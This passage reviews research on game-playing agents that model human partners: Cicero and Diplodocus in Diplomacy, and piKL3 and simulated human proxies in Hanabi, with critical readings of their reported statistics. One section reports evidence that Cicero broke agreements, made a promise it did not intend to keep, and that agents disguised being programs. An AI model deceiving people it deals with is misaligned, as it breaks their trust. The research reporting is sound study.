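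Tests against other programs had smaller standard errors, of 1 point for each average. Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. But five of the eight programs in the pool of opponents also used DiL-piKL, so they probably resembled Diplodocus's simulated players more than real people do.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak".

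The experts' criticisms are more useful than their rankings for understanding how the agents treat people. BRBot sent signals of friendship to almost everyone, including nonsensical offers of support. An agent might learn this if the clones it trained against rewarded such offers more than people do. Diplodocus-High sometimes kept proposing an alliance to a player who had turned it down. Diplodocus-Low, by contrast, reconsidered its alliances every turn, sometimes before they had brought any benefit. Neither Diplodocus agent's planner records how a particular neighbour has responded, though the experts' comments don't establish that this caused the problems.

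### Separating planning from training

The tournament had no version of Diplodocus that played directly from its network, so we can't tell from it how much planning during play contributed. The closest test compared DiL-piKL with plain hedge during play, using the same pool of programs. When the networks had learned only from human games, Bakhtin and colleagues describe switching to DiL-piKL as no improvement in one place and a slight improvement in another. When the networks had trained through self-play with DiL-piKL, using it during play raised scores substantially.

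The regularised planner therefore needed networks trained to work with it. This may be because those networks can propose orders for every type of player and estimate what happens when such players meet. The comparison measures only the benefit of one kind of search over another, because both sides used search.

Another experiment varied the training but gave every agent the same search settings. Agents trained without a penalty for leaving the human anchor scored much lower against six human-like programs than Diplodocus-High did, and their networks became worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

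### Predicting moves from conversation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn, which gives an agent far more evidence about a particular partner. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta agent that combines a planner like Diplodocus's with a language model. Its anchor policy is a clone that predicts orders from the board and the messages. If a neighbour writes that they will attack Munich, the clone raises the probability of that attack.

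This clone is easy to mislead. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Cicero plays England and the clone assigns a 94% chance to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England never agreed. After this message, the clone assigns an 85% chance to Belgium. In human games, people usually write such messages after a real agreement, so the clone treats the message as evidence of one.

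Planning can correct this because it also accounts for what each move would achieve. Cicero chooses its own orders with λ = 0.003. If the clone still gave Norway the remaining 15%, Cicero would choose Norway for an advantage of only 0.003 × log(85/15), or about half a percentage point of expected score. The same calculation helps Cicero judge other players' promises without a separate lie detector in its planner. Cicero gives less weight to a promise if breaking it would benefit the player who made it.

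Because conversations are private, Cicero can't use one simulation in which everyone reacts to everything. If Italy and Austria secretly plan an attack on France, a simulated France shouldn't prepare for it. Cicero therefore plans in stages:

1. It selects 35 likely sets of orders for each player, drawing on both the clone that reads messages and a network trained by self-play.
2. For each of the other six players, it runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL between itself and that player, using only their shared conversation. The other five players follow the self-play network. The simulated types use six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3, which the program adjusts for how uncertain the position is.
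3. It combines the six predictions and allows for agreements that it could not read.
4. It chooses the best orders against the combined prediction, with a small penalty for departing from what its own conversations suggest.

The third stage matters when two other players have coordinated. Suppose Germany will support a French move to either Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero thinks each is 50% likely. Treating the two players as independent would send German support to the wrong place half the time. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders and weights each by

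(probability that the players choose these orders together) / (product of their separate probabilities),

with both figures taken from the self-play network. If that network always has the two countries choose the same place, a matching pair gets a weight of 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 2, and a mismatched pair gets zero.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and its language model writes messages to fit the current plan. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave, and it moves its own forces away. If England refuses, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and stays on the defensive. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to abandon Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

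The self-play training did not include conversations, which would have taken a great deal of computation to simulate. The researchers instead used an anchor that predicts all seven players' orders jointly. The anchor learned from human games how allies tend to coordinate, without access to the messages they exchanged.

### Cicero's league results

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. The other players were not told that their games included a program. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero averaged 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Of the 19 participants with at least five games, only one had a higher average, 35.1% over 11 games.

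Cicero averaged 25.8% over 40 games, 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. This is a strong result, and it required people to cooperate with Cicero. Describing it as "more than double" the opponents' average makes it sound stronger than it is, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%. When Cicero gets 25.8%, the other six must average about 12.4%.

The league tested only the complete agent, so we can't tell from the human games how much planning, self-play training and conversation each contributed. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and that move took place. Cicero's final orders produced 2.60 such supports per game, compared with 2.08 for the orders it had planned before talking and 3.51 for human players in the same games. Conversation seems to have helped Cicero coordinate, though it still coordinated less well than people did with each other.

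Brown and colleagues tested the parts separately in simulated games. The table shows the average score of one agent playing with six copies of another. The imitation agent uses clones to choose both its orders and the plans behind its messages.

| One agent | With six imitation agents | With six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Cicero with its value network trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
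| Full Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |

The middle row nearly isolates the effect of planning during play. Without self-play training for its value network, Cicero still scored much higher than the imitation agent, and self-play training raised the score further. The comparison is not exact, because the two agents also differed in how they chose what to talk about, but it suggests that planning and self-play training both helped.

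The imitation agents were poor substitutes for people, however. Cicero averaged 13.7% with them when silent and 32.0% when it sent messages. When Brown and colleagues changed a timing rule so that it sent about four times as many messages, its average rose to 50.4%. The content of the messages hardly mattered, and removing the filters that block nonsense raised the score because more messages got through. Frequent friendly messages usually accompany friendly behaviour in human games, so the imitation agents had learned to respond to the number of messages. In games with six Ciceros, the version that sent more messages averaged only 15.7%. Brown and colleagues warn that games with imitation agents may therefore be unreliable for judging changes in dialogue.

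### The 2024 retest

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero's success came from communication or tactics. Each of its 24 games had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. Unlike the league's players, these people knew they would face a program. Cicero won 20 games. But its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it and the people had been equally strong. The result still favours Cicero, though less than "20 out of 24" suggests, and its copies could also coordinate with each other.

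To compare persuasion, the researchers recorded what each player intended to do before negotiating. They counted an attempt as successful when someone suggested a different move and the other player made it. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. These rates are uncertain because an automatic parser identified the suggestions, and only about 81% of the successes it flagged were genuine. People also became good at recognising Cicero, with their accuracy rising from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 2022, no one had openly identified it during a game, but those players had not been specifically warned that a program was present.

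Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with only copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Some used full language, some sent only messages about orders, and some sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message was worth 0.2 supply centres more than random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres. Real messages therefore made little measurable difference between copies of Cicero. People may need messages more, because the copies share the same networks and can predict one another without much conversation.

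The evidence on Cicero's honesty is mixed. Bakhtin and colleagues described its dialogue as "largely honest". The 2023 survey *AI Deception* disputes this, citing games in which Cicero broke agreements and one in which it made a promise it never intended to keep. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a parser to detect broken commitments. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, but only about half of the flagged cases were genuine. People suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages, but in only 7.1% of other people's.

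Cicero can break a promise without having planned to. Its messages follow its plan at the time of writing, but it plans again after each new message and plays the latest plan. For promises about later turns, it relies on a model that imitates people rather than on the planner. The planner also doesn't consider how a broken promise will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Cicero uses conversation mainly to predict and coordinate the coming turn, which may help explain why it wins so often but persuades people less well than they persuade each other.

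## Search on top of a trained Hanabi policy, 2022

Unlike Cicero, a Hanabi agent cannot negotiate, so it has to infer what its partner means from hints, plays and discards. In 2022, Hu and colleagues combined regularised search with training in a Hanabi agent called piKL3. They used search to build a stronger human model, trained a best response to that model, and ran search on top of the best response during games with people. All three steps use the piKL penalty, with different values of λ.

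### A human model with several skill levels

To build the human model, Hu and colleagues simulated pairs of players playing Hanabi. The players used Learned Belief Search with a piKL penalty anchored to the human clone. For each game, the researchers sampled a separate λ for each player from clusters centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. A lower λ represents a stronger but less typical player, as in Diplodocus's planner.

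Both players searched, and each wrongly assumed that the other did not. Hu and colleagues relied on the shared anchor to keep this error small, as in the earlier piKL experiments. They also describe a sounder version, in which only one player searches and only that player's side of the game becomes training data.

They generated 250,000 games in this way. Each game took about five minutes on one graphics processor, so the full set took 42 hours on 500 processors. They then trained a new network to imitate the moves in these games. The network also takes the centre of the player's λ cluster as an input, which acts as a skill setting. One round was enough in Hanabi, but the procedure can be repeated with the new network replacing the clone in the rollouts. The clone remains the anchor in every round to keep the model from drifting away from human conventions.

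The new model scored 21.81 in self-play at setting 10 and 22.66 at setting 1, compared with 19.72 for the clone. The new model's two scores are close together and far above the human average of 15.88, partly because it, like the clone, always takes its most probable move. Even so, it probably represents good players better than it does beginners, who make many of the mistakes that search removes.

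*AssistanceZero* (2025) later combined a clone with search to model people in a house-building task, and its results show why one penalty may not suit every purpose. After five minutes, people had finished 42% of the house. A model with a strong penalty predicted their actions best but had finished only 36%. With a weak penalty, the model finished 60% but predicted people's actions much less accurately. The researchers chose a penalty in between, with which the model finished 44%.

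### A best response that prefers human moves

Hu and colleagues next trained a best response to the human model, which drew a new skill setting for each game. They used Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate Q(a), the points still to come after action a. Leaving aside a discount on later points, training moves each estimate towards

points scored now + Q(a′) on the agent's next turn,

where a′ is the action with the highest Q(a) + 0.1 log τ(a), and τ(a) is the clone's probability for the action. Ordinary Q-learning would use the action with the highest Q(a). The penalty influences which action the agent takes, but training doesn't subtract it from the score, so Q remains an estimate of points in the game.

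With λ = 0.1, an action that the clone considers a hundred times less likely than the customary one must be worth 0.46 points more, and one ten thousand times less likely must be worth 0.92 points more. The search therefore favours the customary move when two actions are worth nearly the same, and an unusual one only when it gains substantially more. The penalty can be weaker than in the human model because the aim is no longer to predict what people do.

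The trained agent averaged 22.99 points with the human model at setting 10 and 23.34 at setting 1. The best response trained without a penalty scored about the same, 23.19, with the plain clone, a much weaker partner. This fits the suspicion that the best response had learned to exploit the clone.

### Search during play

The best response still had to play with people who might take the game into states that were rare or absent in its training. Hu and colleagues therefore added search during play. It has the same structure as the search that produced the human model, but different networks fill the roles:

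| | Building the human model | Playing with people |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy | Clone | Best response |
| Agent's own moves in rollouts | Clone | Best response |
| Partner's moves in rollouts | Clone | Human model without a skill setting |
| Games that trained the belief model | Clone with itself | Best response with that human model |
| λ | Around 1, 2, 5 or 10 | 2 |
| Rollouts per move | 10,000 | 5,000 |

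The simulated partner has no skill setting because the agent would otherwise have to guess how good its real partner is. Hu and colleagues trained it on the same games as the original human model, so it imitates a mixture of the four skill levels.

The clone is no longer the anchor, so human data influences the search only through the networks trained earlier. At λ = 2, the search is meant to keep the best response's move unless an alternative is much better.

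### Turning estimated scores into probabilities

The penalty requires a probability for every action, but the best response estimates a score, Q(a), for each action and takes the highest-scoring one. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they converted the scores into anchor probabilities. They mention softmax, a common conversion that makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(a)), only in calculating how long the agents should pause before moving. The pauses helped to hide which players were programs.

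The way network values are converted into anchor probabilities affects how easily search can change the move. Suppose the network values action a G points above action b. If the anchor gave all its probability to a, search could never choose b. With softmax, a is exp(G) times as likely as b, so at λ = 2, b must score more than 2G points above a in the rollouts for search to switch to it. A third option reuses the penalty from training and makes each probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/0.1). If the clone gives both actions equal probability, b must then score more than 20G points above a. The examples below start from assumed anchor probabilities, so their thresholds hold whichever conversion produced them.

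### How search can stop a blunder

Hu and colleagues argue that search can prevent the worst mistakes in unfamiliar states because the consequences of those mistakes often appear within a few simulated moves. A simulator can apply the rules and show that a move ends the game, even if the network has not learned in training to recognise the move as bad.

In an invented example, the team has one life left, and its stacks stand at 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, for 18 points. Early in the game, the partner pointed out that one of the agent's cards is a 3. Only the last stack needs a 3. There are two 3s of each colour, and four of the ten are already on the stacks. Of the other six, two are playable and four are useless, so if the agent has seen none of them, its card has a one-in-three chance of being playable.

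The person has played oddly, and the best response now gives a 90% probability to playing this card and 8% to discarding it. A failed play scores zero, and a successful one leads to a final score of 21 on average, so rollouts value the play at 7 points. They value the discard at 20. By the switching rule derived earlier for piKL, the search changes the move only if the gain exceeds

2 × log(0.90/0.08) ≈ 4.8 points.

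The actual gain is 13 points, so the agent discards the card and the game goes on.

With the same anchor probabilities, the search would have kept a hint worth 20.0 points rather than switch to a discard worth 20.6. That loses 0.6 points if the rollouts are right, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. With 20 legal actions, each gets 250 of the 5,000 rollouts. If final scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average for each action has a standard error of about 0.3.

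The high threshold also allows some serious risks. In the last-life example, the search would intervene only if the card had more than about a 28% chance of failing. At 25%, the agent would still play the card, even though this would lower the expected score by 4.25 points compared with discarding it. Mistakes that lose one of several lives may be even harder to catch, because the team can often continue and score most of the remaining points.

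Earlier results indirectly support the argument. In Hu and colleagues' 2021 experiments with Learned Belief Search, one-move rollouts achieved 63% of the improvement from exact search for the weakest blueprint, but only 4% for a larger network that already scored 24.42. This difference would be expected if short simulations mainly catch obvious mistakes, which a strong policy rarely makes in familiar games. However, the partner in those experiments always followed the blueprint, and a weak policy's mistakes in familiar states may differ from a strong policy's mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

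The argument also depends on the search remaining reliable in states where the best response fails. Both the best response and the belief model learned from games between the best response and a version of the human model, so a strange sequence of moves is likely to be unfamiliar to both. The best response also plays the agent's later moves in each rollout and may blunder there too. The search adds the simulator's exact rules and a check that discards any hand that contradicts the hints or the visible cards. In the last-life example, this check and a count of the remaining cards are enough to show the danger. Hu and colleagues don't measure how often the belief model stays accurate when the policy fails.

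### When the network is confidently wrong

The search can overrule the best response only if the anchor gives some reasonable alternative enough probability. Suppose the network is almost certain that it should play the useless card, and gives the discard one chance in a million. The required gain is then

2 × log(1,000,000) ≈ 27.6 points.

This is more than the maximum score of 25, so the agent plays the card even if doing so loses the game in every rollout. More rollouts would not help. If 20 points are at stake, the search can't choose an alternative whose probability under the anchor is less than about 1/22,000 of that of the network's top-ranked action.

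How often this happens depends on the missing conversion. With softmax, the network would have to overrate the bad move by 13.8 points to make the alternative a million times less likely. With the sharper formula that reuses λ = 0.1, an error of 1.4 points would be enough if the clone gave both moves equal probability. An error of that size seems quite possible in a state that was not in the network's training data.

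One possible safeguard is to mix a little randomness into the anchor. If 1% of its probability were spread evenly over 20 legal actions, every action would have at least a 0.05% chance. The search would then never need a gain of more than about 15.2 points to overrule the anchor, so it could reject a play that was certain to lose a game worth 20. Lerer and colleagues made a similar allowance for random moves to keep SPARTA's beliefs from becoming empty. Lowering λ would also help, but would make the agent respond to smaller and less reliable differences.

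### How errors in the partner model add up

A long rollout depends on many predictions of the partner's moves. Let ε be the largest total variation between the human model's probabilities and the real partner's on any partner move. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the model assigns 70% to a hint and 30% to a discard, while the person chooses them 72% and 28% of the time, the total variation is 0.02.

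The reasoning is the same as in the earlier worst-case estimate for a best response. At least a share (1 − ε)ᴴ of games go the same way with the model as with the person over H partner moves, and in the rest the final scores can be up to 25 points apart. The error in an action's estimated value is therefore at most

25 × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ] ≤ 25εH.

The simpler limit on the right is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) bounds the error by the distance between the sequences of events that the two models produce, then splits this distance into the errors at each step. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows that each step contributes at most the range of possible values times the total variation.

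If ε is 0.02, for example, the simpler limit is 1 point over two partner moves and 15 points over thirty, which is most of a game. The simpler limit exaggerates the danger in long games because, as *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains, the classic calculation can count more than 100% of the probability as wrong. The limit on the left avoids this and gives 11.4 points over thirty moves, still far more than most differences between sensible actions.

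Comparing two actions can double the error, because the search may overrate one and underrate the other. Over two partner moves, the doubled error comes to 2 points, less than the 4.8 needed to change the move in the example. Over thirty moves, errors could produce a false gain above that threshold. This is a second reason to trust search more when it finds an immediate disaster than when it predicts a small advantage many turns later.

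A failed play on the last life ends the game at once, so its outcome doesn't depend on any prediction of the partner. Even if thirty partner moves remained after the discard, the discard's true average would be at least 20 − 11.4, or 8.6 points. Playing the card could average at most a third of 25, or 8.3. The discard is therefore better however the partner's errors are distributed, provided that ε is at most 0.02 and the true chance that the card is playable is one in three.

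An ε of 0.02 is probably too optimistic for many real partners. The clone predicts human moves with 63.6% accuracy, which leaves room for large differences between it and any one person, although accuracy is not a measure of total variation. At ε = 0.1, the tighter limit is about 4.8 points over two moves and 23.9 over thirty, which rules out almost nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the rollouts start from the correct probability distribution over hands. If the total variation distance between the belief and that distribution is δ, the simpler limit becomes 25(δ + εH). A δ of 0.2 can therefore add 5 points to the error.

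### Why unfamiliar conventions are harder to repair

A misread hint can make the belief almost completely wrong. Suppose that in the earlier game with one life left, the partner pointed out the 3 on the previous turn and uses such hints for cards that are safe to throw away, so the 3 is useless. In the games used to train the belief model, such a hint usually meant "play this card", so the model assigns the 3 a 98% chance of being playable.

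In the rollouts, playing the card is now worth 0.98 × 21, or 20.6 points, and discarding it is worth 20. The search therefore chooses to play the card, as the network does, and the team loses all its points. Removing the penalty or adding rollouts would not help, because playing the card has the higher simulated value.

The simulated partner keeps following the human model even after the real partner has repeatedly acted differently from the model's predictions. The model's inputs include the history of the game, so strange hints can change its predictions, but its weights stay fixed and it can respond only in ways it learned from its training games. If no partner in those games points out useless cards, the model has not learned to predict that a partner who does so will do it again. It may also predict that the partner will play the next card the agent points out, when the real partner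 will discard it.

An unfamiliar state does not necessarily cause this continuing error. If a person makes one strange discard and then plays normally, the human model's next predictions are about as good as usual. The best-response policy may choose poorly after the odd history, but the simulator still has the correct rules and, given a sound belief, can identify which moves would lose the game. With an unfamiliar convention, however, the agent and its partner can each misread every hint the other gives.

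Search can still correct some misunderstandings when the literal facts are clear. If a hint shows that a card is a 1 and every stack already has its 1, the card is useless in every possible hand, whatever the partner meant. Playing it will lose a life in the rollouts.

The search also cannot introduce a new convention, because it misses any move that helps only if the partner also changes policy. Fickinger and colleagues found the same limit in other single-player searches. An unusual hint might show a partner a better system, but the simulated partner can learn from the hint only if the human model already contains such a response.

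*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Yellow 1 was already on its stack. GPT held a second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and a playable red 1. Gemini hinted "1", which pointed out both cards, and expected GPT to play the newly identified one. GPT assumed that a partner would hint only at cards the team still needed, a common convention among human players, and played the older card, which lost the game. A search that sampled possible hands under the same assumption would have placed a playable 1 in both positions and rated the move as safe.

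An agent can't avoid the problem by taking every hint literally, because people rely heavily on what hints imply. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compared how often players' chosen cards failed with the failure rate predicted from the literal information alone. In human pairs, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. When people played with AI partners, their plays failed 16.4 points less often, and in games between AI agents, plays failed 0.6 points more often. A partner who simply hints at playable cards also makes plays fail less often than predicted, so conventions are not the only possible cause. Even so, an agent that used only the literal content of hints would often treat safe cards as risky.

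Human data can teach an agent even subtle conventions if players use them often enough. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) studies moves that make sense only if the partner works out why someone has departed from normal play. One is the finesse, a three-player move in Hanabi. The first player hints at the third player's card, which can't be played until the second player has played an unmentioned card. The second player must infer from the apparently premature hint that their newest card is the missing one. In the experiments, a behavioural clone was much more likely to complete a finesse than the policy trained by self-play. Conventions are difficult for search when they are rare or absent in the games used to train its models.

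In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) tested search on top of a trained policy whose partners used unfamiliar conventions. They trained the policy as a best response to six Hanabi agents from separate self-play runs, then paired it with seven other agents from the same family. The policy averaged 10.29 points without search. Search raised the average to 11.32 with a belief model trained on one agent's games, and to 12.01 with a belief model trained on all six agents' games. The unfamiliar partners averaged about 24 with copies of themselves, so search with the better belief model closed only about an eighth of the gap.

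Muglich and colleagues found that giving the best response access to the belief model's internal state during training helped at least as much as search. It then averaged 12.36 without search, and adding search made no significant difference. Self-play agents use more arbitrary conventions than most people do, so these figures may understate what search can do with human partners. With agents trained by other-play, whose conventions are less arbitrary, the best response trained without that access scored 17.49, and search raised its score to 18.31.

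The low scores are surprising because belief models trained on several agents predicted the hidden cards in an unseen agent's self-play games almost as accurately as a model trained on that agent. They may have been less accurate when the unseen agent played with the best response instead. But even a player who reads every hint correctly must also give hints that its partner understands, and the rollouts simulated partners drawn from the six training agents, not the unseen agent.

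## Tests with people and with simulated people in Hanabi, 2022 to 2026

Muglich and colleagues tested search with programs as partners. Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a plain best response to the human clone in two experiments with people.

### One game with a stranger

The first experiment had 56 testers, recruited through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook advertisements, two Discord channels and the forum of BoardGameArena, the site whose games the clone was trained on. The testers rated their own skill. Each played, in random order, one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. To hide which partner was human, the platform disabled chat and gave everyone random usernames. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

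These are the average scores, with standard errors:

| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

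Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. piKL3's average score was 2.64 points higher than the experts', and the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 if the two averages were independent. Each tester played with all three partners, so comparing each tester's scores across partners might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

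The order also depended on the players' skill. Beginners and intermediate players did better with the agents, while expert testers did best with other experts. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts can predict each other because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. A beginner who has never read about these conventions may not understand an expert's hint.

piKL3's lead over the plain best response is far too small to be meaningful. It averaged 0.45 points per game over 56 games, or about 25 points in total, and 20 of those came from the newcomers. Beginners and intermediate players both scored slightly more with the plain best response.

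Search during play should above all prevent the blunders that lose the last life and reduce the score to zero. The paper doesn't report how many games scored zero, but each zero spreads the scores out, so the averages and standard errors imply at most 20 zeros with the human experts and 13 each with the plain best response and piKL3. The true numbers are probably close to these limits, because teams that keep a life usually finish within a few points of each other. This experiment therefore gives no sign that piKL3 lost fewer games than the plain best response.

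### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to do better with experts, because its human model includes stronger players and its search should help in unfamiliar states. In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

| | Plain best response | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
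| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0% | 31.9% ± 4.4% |

The paper gives p-values of 0.097 for the difference in average score and 0.058 for perfect games. Recalculating them from the table shows that they are one-sided, meaning that they count only results in piKL3's favour as evidence against chance. Two-sided tests, which also allow for piKL3 being worse, would give about 0.19 and 0.12. A one-sided test is defensible here because Hu and colleagues had predicted the direction, but both of their p-values are still above the usual threshold of 0.05, so their description of the results as "strongly suggestive" is generous.

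By the same reasoning about spread, the plain best response had at most eight zeros and piKL3 had at most six. If those were the actual counts, the two extra lost games would explain a little under half of the one-point gap. The rest would come from higher scores in the games the team didn't lose.

Repeated games also give people time to learn an agent's habits, so later games no longer test how well a person and an agent play together when they first meet. Expert testers in the first experiment, who played each agent only once, averaged 16.93 with the plain best response and 19.29 with piKL3. The higher scores in the second experiment may be partly due to this learning, though the experts in that experiment also had a financial incentive and may have been stronger players.

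### Why the best response scored less with people

The plain best response averaged 23.19 with the clone it had trained with, 16.73 with the testers and 21.21 with the experts in repeated games. Unfamiliar play doesn't account for the whole drop, because people also make more mistakes than the clone. In self-play, the clone had outscored the people it learned from. A beginner can forget a hint and play a useless card in a position that the agent knows well, and better handling of unfamiliar states would not recover the points lost that way.

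The comparison is cleaner for the 14 expert testers, who averaged 23.14 with human experts but only 16.93 with the plain best response, a gap of 6.2 points with a standard error of about 2.5. The experts clearly had the skill to score well, and the agent could score 23 with a partner it knew, so the most likely explanation is that the agent and the experts misunderstood each other. Hu and colleagues note that strong players tend to play on sites other than BoardGameArena, so games from that site may contain few examples of their conventions.

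These scores still don't show whether the agent blundered in strange positions or misread what its partner meant. Game records could help separate the two, but Hu and colleagues report only final scores. With the records, researchers could check what probability the agent's belief model had given to the card's true identity before each failed play. If the belief was good, the policy made a blunder that search could have caught. If the belief was badly wrong after a hint, the agent more likely misread a convention.

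### The missing test of search

piKL3 differs from the plain best response in three ways. It trained with a stronger and more varied human model, it trained with a penalty for unusual moves, and it searches during play. Hu and colleagues write that they couldn't afford enough games to test each component separately. The contribution of test-time search with people is therefore unknown. It may account for all of piKL3's advantage or none of it, and it may even have lowered the score while better training raised it.

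The most useful missing comparison is between the same trained agent with and without search. It would probably need more games than the original experiment. If scores varied as much as they did in the repeated games, a one-point gap would reach two standard errors after about 270 games with each agent. If search contributed a third of a point, reaching that threshold would take about nine times as many, or roughly 2,400 games with each version.

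Researchers could learn from the existing games with much less effort by rerunning the agent in every recorded position, with and without search, and counting how often search rejected a play that would have lost a life. This would show whether search was preventing such losses or mostly leaving the policy's choice alone, though not how the person would have responded to the new move.

### Building simulated people

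Because experiments with people are expensive, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides human proxies for testing Hanabi agents, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Development of the proxies began with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of techniques that players learn gradually and combine in different ways.

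Each proxy began as a clone trained on these games. It then played with copies of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to minimise

(1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ D(clone ‖ proxy).

D is the KL divergence, and λ was 0.3 for one two-player proxy and 0.2 for the other. These values are not comparable with piKL's, because the two terms have different scales. The divergence also takes the policies in the opposite order. piKL's version heavily penalizes using a move to which the clone gives almost no probability, while this one heavily penalizes abandoning a move that people often make. Suppose the clone gives a strange move a probability of one in a million, and the proxy raises it to 5% by shrinking every other probability slightly. The divergence is then about 0.49 in piKL's order and 0.05 in the challenge's, so the proxies can pick up new moves with a smaller penalty.

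The extra training mainly reduced how often the agents scored zero. The two-player clones had scored zero in 11.4% and 17.7% of games with copies of themselves, compared with 0.1% or less for the finished proxies. Their average scores rose by 3 and 4 points, to 22.55 and 22.97. The three-player clones had scored zero in 75.8% and 66.0% of games, compared with less than 1% for the finished proxies.

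The two-player proxies still predicted 63% of human moves in games outside the training data, somewhat fewer than the clones did. They gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much as people did about the cards they played. The designers reviewed every move of one game and judged that 88% followed the H-Group conventions. Many of the mistakes looked like ones a person would make, such as applying a real convention where it didn't fit.

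Entrants receive 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games, less than 3% of the data used to build the proxies. They never receive the proxies, which run on the designers' server. After registering an experiment, an entrant may play one set of 1,000 games in each setting. These limits prevent entrants from training an agent to exploit the proxies, as a best response can exploit a clone. In an optional second task, the agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

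### Scores with the proxies

The designers published the first set of results themselves. In the table, "released games" means the small set of games that entrants receive. The last two rows are reference scores obtained with the full data.

| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
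| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone with regularised training | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | Written description | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full data | 22.59 | 18.80 |
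| Proxies with each other | Full data | 22.76 | 20.86 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played only 100 games in each setting instead of 1,000.

None of these agents runs rollouts during play, so the table doesn't show whether search helps. In the two-player game with full data, search has little room to improve scores, since the best response is within 0.2 points of the proxies' own score. Search would have more room in the three-player game, where the best response averaged 11.89, or with the small data set, where it averaged 19.41.

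Off-belief learning did better than every method that used the released games, although it had seen no human play. The designers think this suggests that existing methods make poor use of small amounts of human data. However, fourth-level off-belief agents did much worse with Siu and colleagues' mixed pool of programs, so a good result with one kind of partner may not carry over to another.

The agents ranked very differently on the prediction task. Among those limited to the released games, the clone predicted human moves best in the two-player game, with 46% accuracy, but averaged only 2.12 points with the proxies. The best response predicted 25% of moves and averaged 19.41 points. A clone can copy most ordinary moves and still lose its last life through a few bad ones, and a best response can score well with moves that people seldom choose.

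### Training without the penalty

To test the penalty, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* trained eight more two-player agents from a single new clone, changing only λ. The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves and scored an average of 19.53 when playing with a copy of itself. The last two columns cover 5,000 games that each agent played with a copy of itself.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
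|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
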